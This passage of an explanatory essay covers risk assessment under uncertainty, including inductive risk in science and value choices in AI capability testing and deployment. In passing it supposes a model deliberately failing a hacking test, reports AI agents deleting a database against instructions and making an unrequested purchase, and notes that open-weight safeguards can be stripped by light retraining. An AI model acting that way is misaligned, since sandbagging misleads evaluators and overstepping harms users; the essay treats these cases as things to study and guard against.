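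The third row concerns the cost of safety. A government might reasonably ignore the developer's expenses because it believes companies should pay to make their own products safe. ALARP is a compromise between ignoring the cost and counting it in full. The checks would cost $600 million and prevent 30 expected deaths, a benefit valued at $300 million. A regulator using ALARP would require the checks unless it considered a cost of twice the benefit grossly disproportionate.

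The last row concerns caution. Both estimates come from the same experts and the same evidence, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give the possibility that the best estimate is too low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a larger safety margin for graver and less reversible harms, which would favour the high estimate here. The size of the margin depends on how bad a mistake in either direction would be.

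Evidence can also change the decision. If further research reduced the best estimate to 1 in 20,000 and the high estimate to 1 in 5,000, the developer would release the model under all four sets of judgements, though in one case with checks. The value judgements decide the outcome in the original example because the harms and benefits are of similar size.

A fixed threshold could lead to a different answer again. If a regulator prohibited any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing 100,000 deaths, the developer could not release this one even with checks, which reduce the chance only to 1 in 5,000. The model's benefits would not change this decision. The regulator should have considered benefits when setting the threshold, and could have set a looser one if it expected such models to save many lives.

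### When moral theories disagree

The example assumes that the developer knows its own values, but a decision-maker may be unsure whether to maximise welfare, protect the most vulnerable or respect individual freedom. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty.

Van de Poel illustrates it with an official who is deciding on a lockdown during the Covid-19 pandemic. To keep the example simple, the official knows all the consequences and is unsure only about how to judge them. The official has 30% confidence in a utilitarian theory, which seeks the greatest benefit for the greatest number. A social justice theory, which gives special weight to vulnerable people, gets 50%, and a libertarian one, which seeks to minimise restrictions on freedom, gets 20%. A popular method is to score each option under each theory and average the scores, weighted by the official's confidence. With van de Poel's hypothetical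 scores, a full lockdown wins:

| Option | Utilitarian (30%) | Social justice (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

Other methods give different results. The partial lockdown wins if the official uses each theory's ranking of the options instead of its scores, or compares the options two at a time. Following only the most trusted theory leads to a full lockdown. Choosing the option with the highest minimum score leads to no lockdown, because its lowest score is 10, compared with 5 and 0 for the others. If the official asks which option is most likely to be morally permissible, no lockdown and a full lockdown tie. To settle the moral disagreement, the official must therefore also choose a method, and that choice is just as hard to justify.

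Van de Poel has two main objections to averaging. The first is that it assumes scores from different theories are on the same scale, but it is unclear what it would mean for a libertarian's 60 to be larger than a utilitarian's 50. The second is that officials can't properly explain the resulting decisions to people confined to their homes, who deserve a moral reason and not just the fact that an option had the highest weighted average.

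Following the most trusted theory avoids both problems but can be reckless. Suppose a decision-maker has 51% confidence in a theory on which one option is slightly better, and 49% in a theory on which the same option is terrible. Ignoring the second theory altogether seems wrong.

Van de Poel recommends deliberation instead. He treats the theories as sources of reasons that may all be relevant, so decision-makers don't have to rely on one of them being right. They can imagine looking back after each possible outcome and ask whether the decision would still seem acceptable, a method he adapts from Hansson. They then try to avoid outcomes that no credible theory would accept. Moral uncertainty can be a reason to take extra precautions, look for new options or choose something easy to reverse.

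He acknowledges that this procedure is incomplete. It may leave several acceptable options or none, and two careful groups could deliberate and still disagree. But it gives the people affected reasons that they can examine and dispute.

The two health boards could use this approach. The northern board may find it hard to defend not having a person read messages about chest pain if it imagines explaining a death to the patient's family. The southern board may also struggle to defend its refusal once it considers a nurse who missed another emergency because she was busy sorting routine messages. Both might then accept a one-year trial in which the software sorts most messages, a nurse reads any that mention chest pain, and patients can ask for a human reader. They could agree to this without changing their moral theories, although they might still disagree about what to do afterwards.

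## How the cost of being wrong enters the estimate

If the software gives each message a probability of being urgent, the two health boards would still have to decide, even after a one-year trial, how high that probability must be before a nurse reads the message straight away. If the threshold is too low, nurses waste time on routine messages, and if it is too high, urgent messages wait.

### Where to set the cut-off

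Call the cost of a false alarm C₁ and the cost of a missed harm C₂, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If a message has probability *p* of being urgent, sending it to a nurse has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C₁, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*. Leaving it in the queue has an expected cost of *p*C₂. Sending it is therefore better when

*p*C₂ > (1 − *p*)C₁

Adding *p*C₁ to both sides gives *p*(C₁ + C₂) > C₁, so the nurse should read the message when

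*p* > C₁ ÷ (C₁ + C₂)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A message with a 20% chance of being urgent would stay in the queue with the first cut-off and go to a nurse with the second. The software would calculate the 20% the same way for both boards, and they could both accept it while disagreeing about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

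The effect is clearer with many messages. Suppose that out of 10,000 messages, the software gives 9,000 a 0.1% probability of being urgent, 600 a probability of 20% and 400 a probability of 80%. If these probabilities are accurate, 449 messages are urgent (9, 120 and 320 from the three groups). The last two columns give the total cost, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Cut-off | Messages read at once | False alarms | Missed | Cost if errors are equally bad | Cost if a miss is nine times as bad |
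|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 80 | 129 | 209 | 1,241 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 560 | 9 | 569 | 641 |
| None (nurses read everything) | 10,000 | 9,551 | 0 | 9,551 | 9,551 |

The best cut-off depends on how bad people judge each kind of error to be, and the choice of cut-off changes the risk to patients. With the 10% cut-off, the software misses 2% of urgent messages, and the boards used that figure to estimate one serious harm per 50,000 patients. With the 50% cut-off, it misses 29%, and if nothing else changed, the risk would be about one in 3,500. So an assessor can't estimate the software's risk until somebody has decided how bad a miss is.

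Correct decisions usually have costs too. Dressel's *Inductive risk* gives a more general formula that compares all four outcomes. It reduces to the one above if C₁ is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing, and C₂ is how much worse a miss is than correctly acting. Suppose a nurse's time costs 1 whether or not the message is urgent, a patient who gets help in time still suffers harm worth 10, and a patient left waiting suffers harm worth 100. Then C₁ is 1, C₂ is 100 − 11 = 89, and the cut-off is about 1.1%. The boards can time the nurses and follow up the patients, but they have to decide how many minutes of a nurse's time it is worth spending to prevent one heart attack. The same formula applies to a cancer test or a bail decision, with different costs.

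### Safety margins

A safety margin is a gap left between the estimated risk and the limit to allow for error in the estimate. Choosing its size takes a value judgement as well as engineering, because it means weighing the error of accepting a system that is too risky against the error of rejecting one that is safe enough.

Suppose a regulator allows at most one serious harm per 25,000 patients a year. The best estimate for the clinic software is half that, with a 90% range from one in 200,000 to one in 12,500, a factor of four either way. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 20% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. A regulator who thinks refusing software that meets the limit is as bad as approving software that exceeds it will approve whenever that chance is below 50%, and so will approve this software. One who thinks wrongly approving it is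 nine times as bad will approve only when the chance is below 10%, and so will refuse.

The second regulator could get the same result by requiring a margin between the best estimate and the limit. The best estimate would have to be about a third of the limit for the chance of exceeding the limit to fall to 10%.

| How much worse it is to approve wrongly than to refuse wrongly | Highest acceptable chance of exceeding the limit | How far below the limit the estimate must be |
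|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | No margin |
| 9 times | 10% | 2.9 times lower |
| 19 times | 5% | 4 times lower |
| 99 times | 1% | 7.1 times lower |

The margin also depends on the evidence. If a larger trial narrowed the range to a factor of two either way, the regulator who accepts a 10% chance would need a margin of only 1.7. A reader therefore can't tell from "a margin of three" whether the company had poor data or was cautious. This simplified calculation treats software a hundred times over the limit as no worse than software slightly over it. If the harm grows with the excess, the margin should usually be larger.

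### The argument from inductive risk

In these examples, assessors supply a probability and somebody else decides what to do about it. Many philosophers doubt that the work divides so neatly. Their main reason is the argument from inductive risk, which is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, with the consequences that follow. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known version of the argument is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

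1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would want much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

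Rudner thought the earlier, simpler arguments that science involves values were weak. People choose which problems to study partly by their values, for example, but that choice comes before the research begins. Personal bias can distort results, but a better scientist would have less of it. His own argument applies even to a perfectly unbiased scientist, who would still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis.

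Statistical tests make this decision visible. Researchers commonly report an effect if results at least as extreme as theirs would be unlikely without one, and they often set the threshold for "unlikely" at 5%. At that level, they will wrongly report an effect in about one in 20 cases where none exists. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, which had become established through practice. A researcher who follows the convention may never think about the consequences of an error, but the convention still sets the rate of false positives.

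Critics have denied that scientists need to accept hypotheses, or that the ethical consequences of a mistake should affect whether they accept one. Hardly anyone disputes that evidence falls short of certainty.

### Reporting probabilities and accepting nothing

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. In his view, they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people act on that.

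His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who plans to inject children needs to be more confident that the batch is safe than a vet who plans to inject pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe, the standard of proof will be wrong for at least one of them. Under the stricter standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each compare it with their own cut-off.

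Suppose testers think there is a 3% chance that an AI model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer might set a cut-off of 10% for releasing the model to a few vetted laboratories and 1% for publishing the weights, which anybody could then copy. It could then reasonably release the model to the laboratories and refuse to publish the weights. A report that described the ability as "ruled out" would be adequate for the decision about the laboratories but would mislead whoever decided whether to publish the weights.

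Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and he admitted others. Nobody had a fully satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, and physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

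The objection is more convincing as a point about how the testers arrived at 3% than when taken literally. They had to stop checking at some point and write a number down, and different data or a different method might have produced 1% or 8%. Taken literally, the objection seems to start an endless series, with a probability for the 3%, then a probability for that probability. In practice, testers soon run out of things to calculate, and they can use a figure without declaring it true.

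### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi took a position between the two. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984, first published in 1960), he argued that scientists can and should accept hypotheses without letting their personal values affect the inference. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), he challenged the assumption that accepting a hypothesis means acting on it. A toxicologist might believe that a drug is safe and still refuse to sign the certificate, because signing has consequences that believing does not.

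Levi agreed that evidence alone does not determine what to believe. According to Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Levi thought the values involved should be scientific ones, mainly learning something informative and avoiding error. He expressed the trade-off as an index of boldness, *b*, between 0 and 1. If there are *k* possible answers to a question, the scientist rejects every answer whose probability is below *b* ÷ *k* and believes the truth is among the rest.

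Suppose a model fails a hacking test, and testers consider four explanations: the model lacks the skill (55%), the test software is faulty (22%), the instructions were unclear (15%), or the model failed deliberately (8%). With *b* at 1, they reject every explanation with a probability below 25%, which leaves only lack of skill. With *b* at 0.5, the threshold falls to 12.5%, and they reject only deliberate failure. With *b* at 0, they reject nothing and suspend judgement. The rule does not include the damage that a model skilled at hacking could do.

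This is a reasonable account of curiosity, but it shows why a boldly formed belief is a bad basis for a safety report. A tester with *b* at 1 would believe that the model lacks the skill despite a 45% chance that something else explains the failure. Levi could reply that the tester should consider the stakes before acting on the belief, but publishing a finding is an act. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so a mistaken one can do harm, and that scientists, like everyone else, have a responsibility to consider the foreseeable harm from their mistakes. Levi's distinction between believing and acting therefore applies better to testers' private beliefs than to what they tell a developer or regulator.

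### Choices made before the conclusion

Douglas's larger contribution was to look at earlier stages of research. Even a scientist who never announces a conclusion has to choose methods and classify data, and mistakes in either can have serious consequences.

Her examples come from experiments on dioxin and cancer. A two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, so researchers could rarely afford to reduce both false positives and false negatives by using many more animals. They had to accept more of one to get fewer of the other. A stricter test of significance produces fewer false positives, sparing industry needless costs, but more false negatives, leaving the public less protected.

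The classification of the data was harder still. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats that became central to the regulation of dioxin. A pathologist re-examined the same slides of rat liver for the EPA in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. These are the numbers of rats in which they found liver tumours:

| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
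|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

In all three readings, rats given the two higher doses had significantly more tumours, so the readings agree that dioxin caused tumours in these rats but differ on how many. At 10 nanograms, the tumour rate was above that of the undosed rats by about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading, 35 in the 1980 reading and 16 in the 1990 reading. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading. The 1990 team used newer standards for classifying liver damage and still had to settle disagreements by majority vote.

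Douglas points out that some slides were borderline and the pathologists had to classify them anyway. She does not accuse them of cheating. The more borderline growths they classified as cancerous rather than harmless, the more dangerous dioxin would look. Researchers can normally hide which animals received which dose, so that any bias affects all groups alike. In this case, the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so an experienced pathologist could often tell which animals had received them.

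She also limits the role of values. A scientist who hopes that dioxin is harmless must not treat that hope as evidence. Values may affect only how much evidence the scientist demands, given the harm that each kind of mistake would do. The rule is sound but hard to enforce, because a scientist who reads borderline slides hopefully could produce the same table as one who reads them with concern for needless regulation.

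### Several models for the same mice

The Red Book committee described a similar problem in 1983. When assessors extrapolate from the doses given to animals to the far smaller doses people are exposed to, several mathematical models may fit the same results.

Such models can differ greatly at low doses even when they are hard to tell apart at high ones. Suppose 10% of mice develop tumours at the highest dose. If the risk is proportional to the dose, 5% of mice should develop tumours at half that dose. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, 2.5% should. In a group of 50, that is two or three mice compared with one or two, a difference that chance could easily hide. At a thousandth of the highest dose, which is closer to what people might be exposed to, the first model predicts a risk of one in 10,000 and the second predicts one in 10 million.

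The National Academies committee printed five curves that fitted the results of one mouse experiment about equally well but diverged below the tested doses. In a study of a cancer-causing nitrosamine, scientists used three models to calculate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The answers were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the highest was 90 times the lowest.

The committee thought most experts would dismiss one of its five curves because no plausible biological mechanism could produce it. It considered a threshold model, in which doses below some level are harmless, plausible but impossible to confirm. The experiment on 24,000 animals seemed to show such a threshold for bladder tumours until analysts plotted the results on a finer scale and saw that tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses.

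The committee called the remaining alternatives inference options. It listed 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where assessors have to choose between such options, for example when deciding whether to count benign tumours or which animals to rely on. Where science does not favour one option, an assessor may choose the more protective one. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the political and economic decisions of risk management.

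Suppose toxicologists give a 20% chance to the model in which risk is proportional to dose, and the regulator wants to ban the substance only if that model is right. By the cut-off formula, a regulator who considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a needless ban should ban the substance, while one who considers them equally bad should not. If the toxicologists report only the result of the model they prefer, they make this decision for the regulator.

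The effects of cautious choices also multiply. An assessor who doubles the estimate at each of five steps will report a risk 32 times the best estimate. The choice of method for converting doses from animals to humans could alone change the result by a factor of up to 35. A manager who then adds a safety margin counts the caution twice, perhaps without knowing it.

An agency still makes a value judgement when it sets its options in advance and applies them to every chemical. But it can no longer adjust the science to fit each decision, which critics at the time feared agencies would do.

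### Hedged findings

Jeffrey's reply required a probability, which assessors often cannot justify when their models diverge this much. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that they don't need one. They can report a range, give the result under each model, or make a conditional statement such as "if the risk is proportional to the dose, about one person in 10,000 will fall ill". They can handle borderline slides and significance levels the same way. None of this requires them to make a choice that the evidence does not support. Betz's example to follow is the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which has formal guidance on how to express uncertainty.

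Betz defends this practice by arguing that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should choose public goals, and they can't do so if experts have already built their own goals into the findings. A regulator who is told only that a substance is safe may be adopting a toxicologist's view of how to weigh jobs against cancers.

Douglas has replied that even a statement of uncertainty can be wrong, and that somebody must judge whether the error matters. Betz answers that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. For example, they can replace "the risk is one in 10,000", which is doubtful, with "the risk is somewhere between zero and one in 10,000, if one of these two models is right", which is very hard to dispute. He thinks it is unreasonable scepticism to demand more certainty than that.

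Betz is probably right that assessors can nearly always find a statement safe enough to make, but safer statements tend to be less useful. A regulator who learns that the risk lies between zero and one in 10,000 may be no closer to a decision. An assessor who narrows the range to help will need to judge which possibilities are too unlikely to mention. Betz acknowledges the concern that over-careful advice could be ignored or lead to worse decisions, and he calls for more research on it, though he notes that the critics who raise it have offered little detailed evidence.

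More recent work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks that, for practical reasons, these advisers must make value judgements to put their findings into a form policymakers can use. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's reply in a new way and argues that letting scientists' values affect their findings is in tension with principles of research ethics.

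Dressel distinguishes the claim that scientists cannot avoid using ethical values from the claim that they sometimes should use them. He imagines an ideal scientist who weighs scientific goals against effects on the rest of the world. This scientist could give those effects no weight, so the argument from inductive risk does not show that ethical values are unavoidable. Dressel thinks the argument better supports the claim that a scientist should sometimes take those effects into account. Betz makes a related point about a scientist who settles an arbitrary choice by rolling a die. It isn't obvious what values the scientist would be using, but rolling the die would be irresponsible if lives depended on the result.

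Testers could choose their methods without thinking about anybody's safety. The practical questions are which of those choices have large enough consequences to matter, and whether decision-makers can see those choices.

### Value choices in AI testing

Testers have to decide how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability. Suppose a model can complete a step of a cyberattack in 2% of its attempts. Ten attempts would have an 18% chance of producing at least one success, while 100 attempts would have an 87% chance. A team that stops after ten will probably report that the model failed, although an attacker with a week to try could easily succeed. Better prompts and tools can make a similar difference.

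Testers can measure how results improve with effort, but they cannot decide when to stop from that evidence alone. Suppose another month of testing would cost $1 million and has a 1% chance of revealing an ability that the team would otherwise miss. The month is worth paying for if missing the ability would cause more than $100 million of damage. This could justify a long search for whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and a short one for whether it can help someone cheat at chess.

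Developers also have to decide how much evidence they need to rule out an ability. Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at solving half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a model solves 20 out of 50, or 40%. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. If the developer assumes that a model is below the threshold until tests show otherwise, it will rule the ability out. If it starts from the opposite assumption, it can't, because the true rate could be above 50%. Under the first rule, even a model that solved 31 of the 50 tasks would pass, while the second would require a score of about 17 or lower.

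These two rules weigh a false alarm against a missed danger differently, although a report could present either as ordinary statistics. The choice between them matters less when there is more evidence. If the model solved 200 out of 500 tasks, the range would narrow to 36–44%, and both rules would give the same answer.

A low score on the test tasks is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and problem. Researchers can infer how a model would do on new tasks of the same kind if the model has not learned from the test data and the tasks are a large enough random sample from one stable source. Broader conclusions need further assumptions. Researchers should state and check these, and limit their conclusions if the support is weak.

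The claim "This model scored 15% on our hacking puzzles" might meet the three conditions. The claim "This model cannot help criminals attack a hospital" also depends on the puzzles resembling real attacks, the testers having drawn out the model's full ability, and the model not having failed on purpose. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and the testers have to decide how thoroughly to check each one before they make the claim. A mistake in that claim would matter more than a mistake about which of two models is better at puzzles.

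The people or programs that grade the tests also have to classify borderline cases, like the borderline slides. If graders of a test like AISI's found nine clear cases of misbehaviour and four doubtful ones in 43 runs, they could report a rate of 21% or 30%, depending on whether they counted the doubtful cases as misbehaviour.

Finally, testers need a default assumption about whatever they have not tested, such as how a model behaves in other languages or after users have retrained it. They can assume that it behaves as it did in their tests, or that it is as dangerous as the worst case they can't rule out. The cybercrime models described earlier assume no safeguards, which raises the risk estimate, and no new kinds of attack, which lowers it. Anthropic chose the cautious default for Claude Opus 4 and applied the stricter safeguards while it was still unsure whether the model had reached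 the threshold for them.

### What testers can leave to the decision-maker

Testers could report many of these choices openly, as Betz recommends, and let the people responsible for the release decide.

| Choice | What testers can report | What the decision-maker can then decide |
|---|---|---|
| How hard to search for an ability | Results at several levels of effort, and whether they were still improving | Whether to pay for more testing or add a safety margin |
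| When to call an ability ruled out | The score and its plausible range | Which way the burden of proof runs, and the cut-off |
| How to classify doubtful runs | The count with and without them | Which count to rely on |
| What to assume about untested cases | The result under each plausible assumption | Which default to apply |

The burden of proof is the easiest value judgement for testers to leave to others. They lose nothing by reporting "20 out of 50, plausibly 28% to 54%" instead of "below the threshold", and a regulator can then apply a different rule from the developer's without repeating the test.

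The search for an ability is harder, because a decision-maker can't recover the results of tests that nobody ran. If the team stopped after ten attempts, it can only say so afterwards. It could instead agree on a stopping rule with the decision-maker before testing starts, such as continuing until two more weeks of work produce no improvement. Fixing the rule in advance also makes it harder for a developer to stop as soon as the results look good, or for a critic to keep testing until they look bad.

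Full disclosure can also be impractical. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 possible results, too many for a board to read. Testers have to select, and a sensible rule is to report the choices that could change the decision. If a model stays far below the limit under every plausible default, the board does not need to see each version. But testers can apply this rule only if somebody tells them roughly where the limit is before they write the report.

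Some judgements are difficult to report because the people making them do not notice them. The Red Book committee observed that a scientist may see a choice as informed scientific judgement while an official sees the same choice as a decision about how cautious to be. A grader who reads hundreds of transcripts may lean towards excusing the model without realising it. A developer could have a second team grade a sample of the transcripts without telling them which model produced it or what the first team decided. If one team found 9 bad runs and the other found 16, the decision-maker would at least know how much the result depended on who graded it.

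## How the deployment setting changes the risk of the same model

Even if two teams of graders agree on every transcript, they have only measured how a model behaves in a test. The harm it does once deployed also depends on where people use it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) argues that risk arises when people use an AI system to answer a particular question, and is not built into the system. The risk grows when people give the system's answer more weight than other evidence, and when a mistake would be worse, more likely or harder to notice in time.

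### What differs between settings

The simplest difference is the number of uses. If the clinic software seriously harms one in 50,000 patients a year, it would harm one patient every five years in a district of 10,000 people, but 200 a year in a country of ten million. A single action can also reach many people. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), scores how harmful an action is separately from its scale. A leaked password is equally sensitive whether the agent sends it to one person or a thousand, but a thousand recipients have more chances to misuse it.

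Risk also depends on who uses the model. A nurse may recognise a wrong answer about a dose, while a patient may follow it. The people exposed to the harm may not be users at all. The same message can also do more damage to a vulnerable person than to a resilient one.

A model's tools and permissions determine what harm its mistakes can cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three features of a setting that affect the risk of people losing control of an AI system: the importance of the systems it works with, its channels to the outside world, and the actions its permissions cover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes two minor incidents. One AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to change any code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. A model that could only write text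 might have misjudged both tasks in the same way, but the user could have ignored its advice.

Human review reduces the number of errors that reach people, but how much depends on how the work is organised. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) interviewed five people who deal with AI risk. One of them, the research director of a medical device company, said that placing the same automation at two different points in a disease-screening service had led to different rates of missed disease and false alarms. This is one person's account, without figures, but it makes sense, because checking every image is a different task from checking only the images a junior reader found doubtful.

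The company also had to decide how much work to leave to people. Its software made almost no errors when it classified about 90% of images and passed the uncertain 10% to the customer's staff. Some customers didn't want to review that many images, but sparing them the work meant accepting a mistake in perhaps one image in 100. Crabtree and colleagues point out that this error rate matters little if the software is distinguishing left eyes from right eyes, but a great deal if it is detecting brain tumours.

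Finally, some mistakes are easier to undo than others. *AURA-Eval* covers both whether someone can restore the data and whether anyone can reverse the real-world consequences. A hospital can restore a deleted appointment record from a backup, but the patient may already have missed the appointment. An error can also be less serious when there is time to catch it. A data scientist at the device company told Crabtree and colleagues that missing a slowly progressing disease may do less harm than one would expect, because the patient will come back and a later screening may detect it.

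### One error rate, two results

Suppose a furniture company and a pharmacy chain use the same model to translate instructions. Each translates a million texts a year, and the model makes a serious error in 0.5% of them. The furniture company's staff check the assembly instructions and catch 90% of the errors. Of the errors they miss, 1% lead to an injury. The pharmacy chain prints its dosage instructions without checking them, and 20% of the errors make somebody ill.

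| | Furniture company | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Texts translated | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors left after review | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of those errors that cause harm | 1% | 20% |
| People harmed per year | 5 | 1,000 |

The pharmacy harms 200 times as many people as the furniture company does with the same model. Differences in review account for a factor of 10, and differences in the consequences of an error account for a factor of 20. If the pharmacy hired reviewers as good as the furniture company's, it would still harm 100 people a year. To match the furniture company's five, its reviewers would have to catch 99.5% of the errors.

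The calculation assumes that the errors reviewers miss are as dangerous as the ones they catch. This may be wrong, because a pharmacist would probably notice "take 50 tablets" but could easily overlook "take two" where the original said one. The model's error rate might also be higher on medical texts than on furniture texts. Both companies can check these assumptions by testing the model and its reviewers on their own texts.

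### Why the limits may differ too

Now suppose the pharmacy improves its checks until it also harms only five people a year. A regulator might still allow the furniture company ten harms a year and the pharmacy only one, so only the pharmacy would exceed its limit. People who buy a bookcase have chosen to assemble it themselves, can look at the pictures, and could have bought a different one. Patients need their medicine, may be unable to read the original instructions, and may not know that software translated them.

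A poisoning may also be worse than a bruised foot, but the estimate should account for that difference in severity. The stricter limit instead reflects what the regulator thinks people have agreed to bear. Whether patients knew about the software and had an alternative are questions of fact, while how much their agreement should count is a value judgement.

The setting can also justify a looser limit. Without translations, patients would have to guess their doses, and 40 might fall ill each year. A regulator could then accept five harms as a large improvement. The pharmacy could also offer every patient a choice between the machine translation and a phone call with an interpreter. Patients who chose the translation would face the same risk per label, but they would have accepted it voluntarily. This argument fails if a patient needs the medicine before an interpreter is available.

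### Stating where a system should work

Because risk depends on the setting, an assessment has to state which settings it covers. Engineers who build self-driving cars do this with an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the system is meant to work. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a snowstorm.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using such domains for AI in general. Her version has five categories:

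- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including users, reviewers and the people whose data the system uses
- the part of the system where harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and language
- assets, such as data, computers and money

Assessors go through the combinations and ask what could go wrong in each. One of Khlaaf's examples combines a health application, race as the relevant characteristic, and a problem in the training data. A program that detects skin cancer was trained on too few images of darker skin, so it is more likely to miss cancers there. The assessors rate that risk, propose a remedy and rate the risk again, and they repeat this until no undesirable risk remains. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihoods, which is often the hardest part.

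Regulators sometimes impose a similar restriction. The research director told Crabtree and colleagues about a small company that wanted to sell software for reading medical images from any camera. The US Food and Drug Administration asked which camera the company had used in its tests, then allowed it to sell the software only for that camera model.

Evidence can show where performance falls, but somebody has to decide how large a drop puts a case outside the domain. The clinic software did much worse for the 100,000 patients who wrote in a second language, and they suffered 15 of the 20 serious harms. If the health boards excluded those patients and had nurses read their messages, the software would cause five serious harms a year instead of 20. The nurses would make mistakes too, and the excluded patients might wait longer, so the boards would have to compare the two arrangements before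 calling the narrower domain safer.

### Models without a single use

A general-purpose model can translate a label, write a contract or look for flaws in software, so its developer cannot define one domain that covers all its uses. Khlaaf considers such a model intractable to assess without a defined domain and wants a separate assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not "generic" vehicles. Her sample lists of 17 application areas and 19 protected characteristics already produce 323 pairs to assess, while an assessment limited to pharmacy labels would have 19.

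Assessing risk within a stated domain works well for accidents in a known application but poorly for deliberate misuse, because a criminal will not keep to that domain. Ziosi and colleagues say that developers must also consider foreseeable misuse, but that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They add that frontier AI makes it harder to distinguish developers from users, since companies adapt one another's models and build them into new products, and that there is no standard way to record who is responsible for which part.

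A sensible division of work would have the developer test for dangerous abilities that matter in almost any setting, such as hacking, while each company that deploys the model assesses its own use. Only the pharmacy knows its patients, but it may know little about how the model works or when the developer will change it, so each would need information from the other.

### Online access and downloadable weights

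A developer can enforce limits on use only while it controls the model. If it offers the model as an online service, it can block requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

Such controls can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a breach of its systems, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). With downloadable weights, a clinic could also run the model on its own computers, so that patients' messages never left the building.

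A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, and users don't have to install its later corrections. Users can also remove the safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because a professional team can do it once and publish the altered model for everyone. Researchers have defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, in some cases by retraining it on as few as ten unrelated examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that there are more ways to attack open-weight models than closed ones, and researchers have studied defences for open-weight models less.

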